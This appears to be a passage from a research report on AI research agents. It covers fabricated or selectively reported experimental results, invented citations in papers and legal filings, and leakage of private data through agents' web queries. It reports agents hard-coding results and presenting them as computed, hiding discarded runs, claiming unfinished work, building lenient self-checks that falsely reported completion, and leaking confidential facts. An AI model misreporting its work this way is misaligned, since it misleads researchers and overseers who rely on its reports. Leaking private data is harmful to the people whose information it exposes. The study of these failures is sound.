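Newer agents also report their results selectively. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all (recounted in Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond fabrication*). After Epoch removed the improperly selected results, little of the claimed improvement remained.

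Researchers define fabrication differently. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) counts undisclosed tuning on the test labels as fabrication, while Luo and colleagues treat it as a separate fault. Fabrication rates from the two are therefore not comparable.

### What a reviewer can detect

Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for these faults in the systems' work. When it saw only the finished paper, it was right in 51 per cent of cases, which is about chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right in 74 per cent. The log lists experiments that an agent ran and then left out of the paper, which are hard to detect from the paper alone.

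Human reviewers can spot some invented results from the text. In the *MLR-Bench* study, one reviewer noticed that random sampling should have scored close to 0.5 but scored 0.65 in the paper. The AI judges found more cases because they could read the code and logs, but they sometimes disagreed with each other. On a ten-point scale for soundness, Gemini gave the papers that o4-mini wrote an average of 2.0, while Claude gave them an average of 5.6.

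Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, offered a more realistic test. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers, with humans as co-authors and additional reviewers. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the AI reviewers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

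*FabScore* later checked 54 of the submissions against their code and found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of them. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of these claims, or 13.8 per cent. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 per cent, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. In the code, the agent had set the rate to 85 per cent and added random noise, which a reviewer who reads only the paper cannot see. The AI reviews that caught a fabricated claim usually did so because the paper contradicted itself. Only 4 per cent of them pointed to a mismatch with the code.

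### FabScore's results by system

To find such cases, *FabScore* uses Claude Code to list every numerical result and figure in a paper, compare each with the code and stored records, and rerun the experiment if necessary. It covered 6,978 claims in 144 papers. The papers came from MLR-Agent, Agents4Science, Sakana's first AI Scientist, and a newer automated system described in *FARS* (2026).

| Source of the papers | Fabricated claims | Claims that FabScore could not check | Papers with any fabrication |
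|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 13.9% | 3.6% | 13 of 30 |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 50.9% | 7.4% | 15 of 30 |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 11.7% | 68.5% | 16 of 27 |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 53.6% | 16.5% | 22 of 27 |
| FARS (2026) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3 of 30 |

*FabScore* classed 21.2 per cent of all claims as fabricated, but it uses that word for any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, including programming errors and wrongly implemented formulas. About 590 claims, or 8 per cent of all claims, involved simulated or hard-coded results or undisclosed synthetic data.

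The accepted Agents4Science papers look much better than the rejected ones, partly because the team could not check two thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Of the claims it could check, 37 per cent of those in accepted papers were fabricated, compared with 64 per cent of those in rejected papers.

Claude Code flagged 144 fabrications in a sample of 30 papers, and people confirmed 142 of them, so its flags are reliable. It probably missed many others. On the same papers, OpenAI's agent Codex flagged 337 fabrications, and people confirmed 270.

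FARS had by far the lowest rate. *FabScore* suggests that better models and a more elaborate division of labour between agents may explain this, but it did not test either explanation.

### Unsolved problems and newer models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents harder tasks in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, almost all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The agents had no time limit, could use the internet and had up to five chances to continue unfinished work. Each agent wrote 15 papers, for a total of 135.

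Of these, 114 (84 per cent) failed an integrity check. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. Many papers had several of these faults.

The check is strict because one failed item fails the whole paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 469 of the 2,376 individual items, or 20 per cent, had failed. Some failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

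Newer models did better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No papers passed from the other six agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and three open models. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It too rated OpenAI's agents the most honest, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. But it passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the judge.

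Agents often failed to notice their own omissions. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out when it wrote the program to launch them. It then built a checker from that program's list instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

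A separate agent may be better at catching false results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found five instances of subordinate agents hallucinating or misrepresenting results. The lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. This shows that such checks can work, but the study covered only two papers, too few to show how reliable they are.

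### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A number that contradicts the records may be invented, or it may be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by checking 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand. They found 53 results without proper support. Six of these did not appear in the agent's files at all, and the other 47 appeared but belonged to something else. For example, one agent reported a score for its own method that the files recorded for the method it was meant to beat.

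The team concludes that misattribution is much more common than fabrication, but its ratio of 47 to six probably exaggerates misattribution's share. When the researchers searched the files for deliberately wrong numbers, each slightly different from one in a paper, they found 88 per cent of them. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something by chance, and the annotators would then probably have classed it as misattributed. In one case, the paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing overhead, but the files contained 1.57 only as a running time in seconds. The clearer cases show that misattribution does occur.

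For the same reason, searching an agent's files for a reported number is not enough, so the team's checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the number's label in the files. Of the 85 results it approved, 78 had proper support. But it approved only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error.

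Some errors enter only when the agent writes the paper. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) gave models an overview of existing research and had them write it up. With a longer overview, the average hallucination score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 9.8 to 2.3. Apparently, models also invent details to fill gaps in their notes when writing the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software insert results into the paper directly from the files, which would prevent most copying errors.

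### Sound analysis, weaker conclusions

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, instead measured whether an agent's statements are correct. Their company, Edison Scientific, developed Kosmos to analyse a dataset and search the literature for up to 12 hours. Each statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code behind it. Scientists the company describes as independent checked 102 statements from three reports.

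| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

On average, each report therefore contained seven inaccurate statements. The interpretations were the least reliable, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Readers are also most likely to remember the interpretations, and no single log entry or source can confirm them.

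The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or literature search and marked a statement as supported if they reached the same result. This is a good test of whether a statement is true, but it would not detect an agent that guessed correctly without running the analysis. The company also chose the three reports, which it calls representative.

### Machine-checked proof

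Mathematics allows a stricter check than experiments do. An agent can write its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Experimental papers have no equivalent, since a program can run without errors and still test the wrong data.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof in Lean. Anyone could verify the proof by running Lean's checker, so nobody had to trust either system's account of its reasoning.

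Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the question that people meant to ask. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula with a careless subtraction may be much easier to prove than the intended one. Erdős's original wording of the factorial problem was faulty, and mathematicians first had to reconstruct what he probably meant. Lean could confirm the proof of the reconstructed statement, but the mathematicians had to judge whether it was the right statement. Lean also doesn't check the explanation in ordinary language that accompanies a proof, where an agent can still overstate the result or wrongly claim that it is new.

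## How much invented material gets past human checks into published work?

The error rates for agents' own reports describe unedited text. Before a scientific paper is published, its authors, who are responsible for every line, could remove an invented reference. So could preprint server moderators, or journal reviewers and editors. Researchers can count how many invented references remain after these checks.

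Invented references are easier to count than other invented material because a cited work either exists or does not. Nature (2026) describes a researcher, Cabanac, who found a citation that resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal, although he had never formally published the work, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. He immediately suspected that an AI system had invented the citation.

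### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made by far the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work that journals have not yet reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed articles.

Their software looked up the title of each reference in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and found 95.1 per cent of the references. The language model GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works and helped repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 per cent. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work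 with the same title.

Some real references still matched nothing, usually because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. Their share was roughly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as ordinary error and attribute only the increase to AI. In simplified form,

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

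The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample of articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

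If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so most of the estimated references are in peer-reviewed articles, not preprints. The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up from the sample to the whole archive, because the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27 per cent of that is under 1,000.

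SSRN's rate is about five times the next highest. Social scientists may cite more invented works, but SSRN's August rate may also come from an untypical group of papers. The 767 references are 1.91 per cent of only about 40,000, whereas the server supplied nearly 400,000 references in an average month if its papers also date from 2020 onwards.

### Why an increase is safer evidence than a list of suspects

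Suppose that 1,000 in every 100,000 references matched nothing in 2021, and 1,400 did in 2025. The increase of 400 is a reasonable estimate of how many were invented, although nobody can say which ones. Counting all 1,400 as invented would overstate the number by 1,000.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier finding that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. The original program had read the references from PDF files and broken valid identifiers by including stray text in them. Of the 939 citations it had classed as phantoms, İlter traced 731 to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was invented. A new check of the source files, with doubtful cases judged individually, found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent.

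Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real publications. One used the correct identifier of a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine but gave it invented authors and a longer title, so a reader who followed the identifier would have found a real paper. The automatic search had marked eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Zhao and colleagues' method also relies on title similarity, so it may accept some such references as real and underestimate the total.

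The excess estimate assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed as common as before, which may be wrong. For example, researchers may now cite more blog posts and technical reports, and if the software fails to filter some of them out, the estimate would rise even if no references were invented. Two of the team's other results make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole increase. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did fields where AI writing was more common (a correlation of 0.44). Neither result proves that a particular reference came from an AI system.

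### How much do authors catch?

In experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of the references that language models suggested were invented. The share in published papers is far lower, but that does not mean that authors removed most of them. Many references never came from an AI system at all. Leaving moderation aside,

published share = a × h × (1 − c),

where a is the share of references that authors took from AI, h is the share of those that the AI invented, and c is the share of inventions that authors caught. If authors took 5 per cent of their references from AI and a fifth of those were invented, arXiv's rate of 0.39 per cent would mean that they caught about 60 per cent. If they took only 2 per cent from AI, the same rate would mean that they caught almost none. Nobody has measured a, so the data cannot show how careful authors are.

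On arXiv, papers with more invented references had senior authors who had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Newer researchers know the literature less well, and in a small team fewer people read the reference list, but these groups may also rely on AI more.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many sound ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Real scientists named in invented references have published, on average, 69 per cent more than those named in comparable real references. A prominent name on a plausible title probably makes an invented reference harder to notice.

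### What moderators, reviewers and editors catch

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who decide whether a submission is suitable for the server. They do not carry out peer review, and nobody designed the process to audit references. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and could compare them with accepted ones. By August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented. The paper gives this as 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, although 2.2 is 5.6 times the 0.39 per cent it reports elsewhere.

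The team estimates that 78.8 per cent of invented references passed moderation. The comparison makes this figure easier to interpret. If rejected manuscripts contain r references for every reference in accepted ones, and their rate of invention is k times as high, then

share that passes = 1 ÷ (1 + k × r).

With 78.8 per cent on the left and k between 4.5 and 5.6, r is about 0.05 or 0.06. If the figures describe the same period, moderators therefore stopped about 21 per cent of the invented references but only about 5 or 6 per cent of all references. That is roughly four times the share of invented references that random rejection would stop. The moderators were presumably reacting to other signs of poor work that tend to accompany invented references.

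For journals, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3 per cent of the preprints' hallucinated references. Reviewers and editors could have removed them, as could the authors when they revised the text.

This figure covers only published papers, so it does not measure the share of all invented references that get past journals. It leaves out papers that were rejected because a reviewer noticed an invented reference. Some unmatched references are also real but obscure works that an editor should keep, and these raise the apparent survival rate unless the calculation removes them. On the other hand, some of the 14.7 per cent that disappeared may have been cut for unrelated reasons, such as to shorten a long reference list.

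More prestigious journals offer limited protection against invented references. The team divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom group markedly more, but the rate in the middle groups varied between 0.11 and 0.24 per cent with no clear trend.

### Inventions that enter the databases

Authors who check a reference often look it up in Google Scholar, which also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. An invented paper can therefore get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in all four collections. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it will miss an invented paper that is cited widely enough.

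*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that Google Scholar listed a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" at a 2024 conference on computational linguistics, but the conference had no such paper. Other authors cited it anyway. They may have copied the entry by hand or through reference software without using AI, so an invented reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI. A research agent that collects its references from the same databases can repeat the error too.

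### Audits of conference papers

Computing researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers have only a few weeks to read several papers each. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025. The papers contained 741,656 references. Software picked out those that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv and compared them with several databases. It flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then checked the flagged references by hand.

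Only 295 of the 2,950 papers contained a confirmed invention, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. Papers with several flags were much more suspicious:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,256 | 5% |
| Two | 526 | 14% |
| Three | 91 | 41% |
| Four or more | 77 | 77% |

Software can easily misread one title, but it rarely makes the same kind of mistake four times in one paper. A cautious editor could therefore start with papers that have three or four flags. Stopping there would save work but miss most cases, because two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags.

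The next table compares this audit with others that counted affected papers.

| Audit | Papers examined | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, 2024 conferences | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 conferences | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| GPTZero, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations*, SIGCSE TS 2026 | All papers in the proceedings | 2.3% |
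| İlter, AI surveys from September 2025 to January 2026 | 50 | 4 (8%) |

According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned most of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and found 100 invented references, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero also reported more than 50 hallucinations at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. The company sells AI detection, so it benefits when such problems appear large. Its staff checked each flagged reference by hand, but the 2026 paper relies on GPTZero's findings and did not check them independently.

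The other audit, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), covers research on computing education. It found 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026. As in Sakai and colleagues' audit, most of the suspicious references were to real works but contained ordinary errors. The surveys that İlter examined had the highest share of affected papers, partly because they averaged 186 references each, compared with about 42 in the papers Sakai and colleagues audited.

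Audits that confirm each invented reference find lower rates than Zhao and colleagues estimate. The 275 affected papers from 2025 contained at least 275 invented references out of about 446,000, or 0.06 per cent. İlter found 0.14 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.39 per cent for arXiv as a whole. Part of the gap arises because Sakai and colleagues stopped at the first confirmed case in each paper, checked only references that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The samples also differ, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate may include some growth in ordinary errors. The evidence supports a sharp rise more strongly than any exact rate.

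Sakai and colleagues also looked for signs that peer review filters out affected papers. Software flagged a reference in 24 to 30 per cent of the 2025 submissions that had been made public before review, compared with 18 per cent of the papers published that year. Reviewers may therefore have rejected some affected papers, but most flags are false alarms, and only about a fifth of submissions had public drafts.

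### How much is due to research agents?

None of these studies shows how many of the invented references came from research agents. Their counts cover every kind of AI use, from a chatbot that formats a bibliography to an agent that writes the whole paper, and in nearly all cases a human author was nominally in charge.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain this timing. Research agents cannot have started the rise, because Google launched the first of the main ones only in December 2024, but they may have contributed to it in 2025. The study's data end in August 2025, before the current generation of models.

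The method also detects only citations to works that do not exist. A citation to a real paper for something it does not contain will pass every check described so far, and agents' raw reports contain many more of these than invented citations. No one knows how many survive into published papers.

### Bans and objections to them

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated material without checking it. Invented references and leftover chatbot comments count as evidence. Nature reports that after the ban, authors can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. They can appeal. arXiv had punished misconduct before, but had no standard penalty for careless use of AI.

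Dietterich argues that authors who fail to check something as simple as a reference have probably not checked the rest either. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, points out that Dietterich announced the rule in a series of posts on X, not on an official arXiv page, though he later confirmed it in an interview.

ScienceAlert objects that the ban could punish dozens or hundreds of co-authors for one person's mistake. Co-authors commonly rely on each other for parts of a paper outside their specialty. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, told *Nature* that banned researchers would simply publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to accept their work.

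The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", which a failed database search does not provide. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 0.63 per cent of the references in 2025 papers. arXiv's August 2025 figures imply about 860,000 references a month, so a similar program would produce about 5,400 flags a month for people to check, most of them false. Moderators already have more work than they can easily handle. Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 requests for support. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

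Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They argue that databases contain invented entries, that authors may copy these in good faith, and that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their contributions. They prefer to give authors a checking tool before submission and ask for corrections afterwards. This is a better response than a penalty when one entry in a list of 40 is bad, but it is less convincing when ten are, because the paper's authors clearly did not look up their sources.

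### Consultants, governments and courts

Outside science, there is no comparable survey, only cases that someone discovered. The table gives five.

| Document | Invented material | Who found it | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report for the Australian government (2025) | Academic references and a quotation from a court judgment | Chris Rudge, an academic in Sydney | A system based on GPT-4o |
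| US government report on children's health (2025) | Studies that do not exist | Journalists at the news site NOTUS | Not disclosed |
| Legal brief in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | At least six court decisions | Opposing lawyers and the court | ChatGPT |
| Legal brief in Louisiana (2026) | Seven quotations | The judge | The chatbot Claude |
| Prosecution record in England (2026) | A court decision, cited three times | The defendant's lawyers | Reportedly an AI answer in a web search |

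In each case, someone outside the organisation responsible for the document discovered the invented material. This does not prove that internal checks usually fail, since errors that a firm catches itself rarely become public. Nobody has shown that a research agent produced any of the five documents.

Deloitte refunded part of its fee and disclosed its use of GPT-4o in a corrected version of the report. US officials played down the false citations in the children's health report. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication on AI by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of hallucinations. The same month, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described five cases in which AI hallucinations had embarrassed governments.

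In the English case, the error survived a second official's review. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at age 11, and her written record relied on the invented decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The boy's lawyers discovered the problem only after the prosecution service sent them the record in October. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The service had made the same kind of mistake before, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026).

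The American cases show that lawyers can make matters worse when someone questions a citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers first defended the invented decisions and then submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The Louisiana lawyer admitted using Claude. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he was fined and had to take a course on using AI.

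### The database of court cases

Courts provide the longest list of discovered hallucinations, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's sources. The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected these cases since April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a case if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He does not test the documents himself, so the database records what courts concluded, and a court can mistake a person's invention or careless copying for the work of an AI.

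Many entries do not identify the AI tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American cases involving lawyers in October 2026. The tool was "implied" in 321 and "unidentified" in 145. Only 117 entries named one, most often ChatGPT but sometimes a product made for lawyers. Another 885 American cases involved people representing themselves, who have no colleague or employer to check their work.

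The number of new cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure is incomplete, and courts often rule months after a lawyer files a document. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models, but it could also occur if lawyers became more careful or judges stopped mentioning false citations.

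Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts because he has found so few cases. But his total excludes invented citations that nobody noticed. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists who searched this year's published judgments from those courts found at least 25 affected cases. That count also includes other uses of AI, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

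## What can outsiders learn from an agent's searches?

An agent that reads private files and then searches the web can leak their contents through the wording of its queries. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) lists these queries as a route of leakage separate from the final answer. An observer who cannot read the queries can still learn a good deal from the sites the agent visits.

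### Why private facts end up in queries

A specific query finds better pages than a vague one. To find the accounts of the dealer chain in Utrecht, the cargo-bike company's agent has to search for the chain by its name, which is in the confidential notes. The model writes the query from all the text it has gathered, which mixes private files with public pages. Unless the developers add a safeguard, nothing marks the details that shouldn't be sent.

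Research questions also build on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose the product manager asks whether any Dutch subsidy would cover the cost of building one bike. The agent finds the cost, €2,900, in her files and then looks for subsidies of that size, for which the most direct query contains the figure.

Agents also search the web for facts that only the private files contain. Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, turns a worker's request into a short query for the search engine Bing. In Microsoft's example, a worker asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product, and Copilot sends Bing the names of the colleague and the product, although the answer isn't on the web.

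Other examples in the same documentation reveal less. In one, a worker writes that the company is considering acquiring Fabrikam, a fictional firm, and asks about Fabrikam's finances. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" without mentioning the acquisition. In another, a worker asks whether Fabrikam has announced anything similar to an internal strategy document. Copilot identifies clean energy as the document's theme and adds it to the query, so the query Bing receives reflects the contents of a private file.

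Microsoft removes user and employer identifiers from these queries, and promises not to use them for advertising or to train generative AI models. But its data protection addendum for business customers does not cover the queries, and neither do its commitments on keeping data in the EU and on HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Administrators can turn web search off. A Microsoft support page updated in February 2026 still describes the same method.

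A software fault can expose much more than a few search terms. In September 2025, website owners began to find what looked like whole ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a service that shows which searches brought up their sites. heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that the consultant Jason Packer counted about 200, some of them very personal. He concluded that ChatGPT had searched Google for the entire prompt instead of a few terms from it. OpenAI said it had fixed an error that affected a small number of searches, but according to TechSpot, the company gave no figure. If Packer is right, the prompts reached both Google and the owners of unrelated websites that ranked for them.

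### How three queries reveal one figure

Search queries that look harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. This is called the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a fictional food retailer, Lee's Market. According to an internal file, the retailer's online traffic grew by 15 per cent in 2020. The agent has to find that figure and then use it to answer a question about public information, such as which year Instagram's share of content was 15 per cent.

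The agent's first two web queries are about the growth in Lee's Market's traffic in 2020. They reveal the question but not the answer, which the agent finds in the internal file. Its next query is about the public fact and uses the figure of 15 per cent. Someone who reads all three queries can guess that the agent stopped searching for the growth rate because it had found it, and that the rate was probably 15 per cent. The guess is correct, although the figure could have come from somewhere else.

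Some leaks are much easier to piece together. In another of the team's examples, the agent gives the secret away in a single query by asking when MediConn, a fictional healthcare company, announced that system enhancements had cut consultation time by 15 per cent.

### The MosaicLeaks test

Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 tasks of this kind, each a chain of questions in which later ones depend on earlier answers. The chains contain 3,403 questions, and 790 of them require both private files and web pages. The private files describe three fictional companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection. The agent plans its searches, chooses documents, reads them and answers in one to five words.

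The observer in the test sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the files, the agent's reasoning or its answers. A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, plays this observer, and the same model separately judges its guesses. The team measures three levels of leakage:

- The observer works out which questions the agent is researching.
- The observer receives a list of questions about the private files and answers at least one correctly from the queries.
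- The observer states a true private fact without having seen any such list.

The main leakage rate is the share of runs in which the observer gets at least one private answer or unprompted claim fully or partly right. Working out the research question does not count. Because partial matches count, the main rate can be higher than the rates for fully correct answers and claims combined.

The observer may make two claims per question, so a chain of three questions gives it six attempts. A run counts as a leak if any of them succeeds, even though a real observer would not know which of the six to believe. But lucky guesses probably add little to the leak rates, since with the same number of attempts the observer succeeded in only 1.1 per cent of runs of the most protected version of the agent, described below.

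The team also selected the tasks to provoke leaks. For each question that linked two documents, a language model wrote two or three trial queries, and the team discarded the question if none of the queries contained the linking detail. The results therefore show how agents behave under pressure to leak, not how often they leak in ordinary runs.

### A warning in the instructions

One simple remedy is to warn the agent that outsiders may see its web queries and tell it not to reveal company information in them. Gurung and colleagues tested six freely available models with and without this warning.

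| Model | Chains solved | Runs that leaked | Solved, with warning | Leaked, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 50.1% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 51.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 60.8% | 1.9% |

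The warning had no effect on StepFun and a modest effect on most of the other models. It worked well only for Gemma 4, which already leaked the least. With the warning, the models mostly searched the web less rather than wording their queries more carefully.

Gemma 4 also solved the most chains, so an agent does not have to leak to succeed at these tasks. Chroma Context-1 leaked relatively little, but it also solved few chains, and an agent that gets stuck early has fewer private facts to reveal.

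### Rewarding success and penalising leaks

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards the better ones. When planning a search, the agent earned 1.25 points for retrieving the document with the answer, 1 point for not searching again once it had that document, and 0.25 points for looking in the right place without finding the document. It also earned 1 point for choosing the right document to read. Another version of the agent had the same rewards but also lost points for queries that leaked information.

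| Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Runs that leaked | Research question guessed | Private question answered | Private fact stated unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Trained for success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% |
| Trained with leak penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

Training for success alone made the agent better at its task but also made it leak much more information. It almost doubled its web queries, from 3.8 to 7.4 per chain, because extra queries could earn points and were not penalised. Adding the penalty cut leakage to about a fifth of its original level and kept almost all of the improvement. The success rate was 58.1 per cent with the penalty and 59.3 per cent without it, a difference of about four of the 344 test chains.

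To apply the penalty, the team needed a quick way to recognise a leak. It trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to estimate the probability, P, that a list of queries reveals a private fact. The agent sends its queries in batches, and each new batch receives two scores:

direct leak = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

combined leak = max(0, P(earlier batches and new batch) − max(P(earlier batches), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the two. The earlier batches are those for the current question and the one before it.

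Suppose P is 0.4 for the queries about Lee's Market and 0.1 for a new query about Instagram, but 0.9 for all the queries together. The direct leak is zero and the combined leak is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent loses 0.4 points for a query that looks harmless by itself.

Suppose that earlier queries have already revealed the secret, with P at 0.9, and the agent sends another revealing query with a P of 0.8. The combined probability can barely rise, so the combined leak is close to zero, but the direct leak is 0.3. Without the direct part, an agent that had leaked the secret once could repeat it with almost no penalty.

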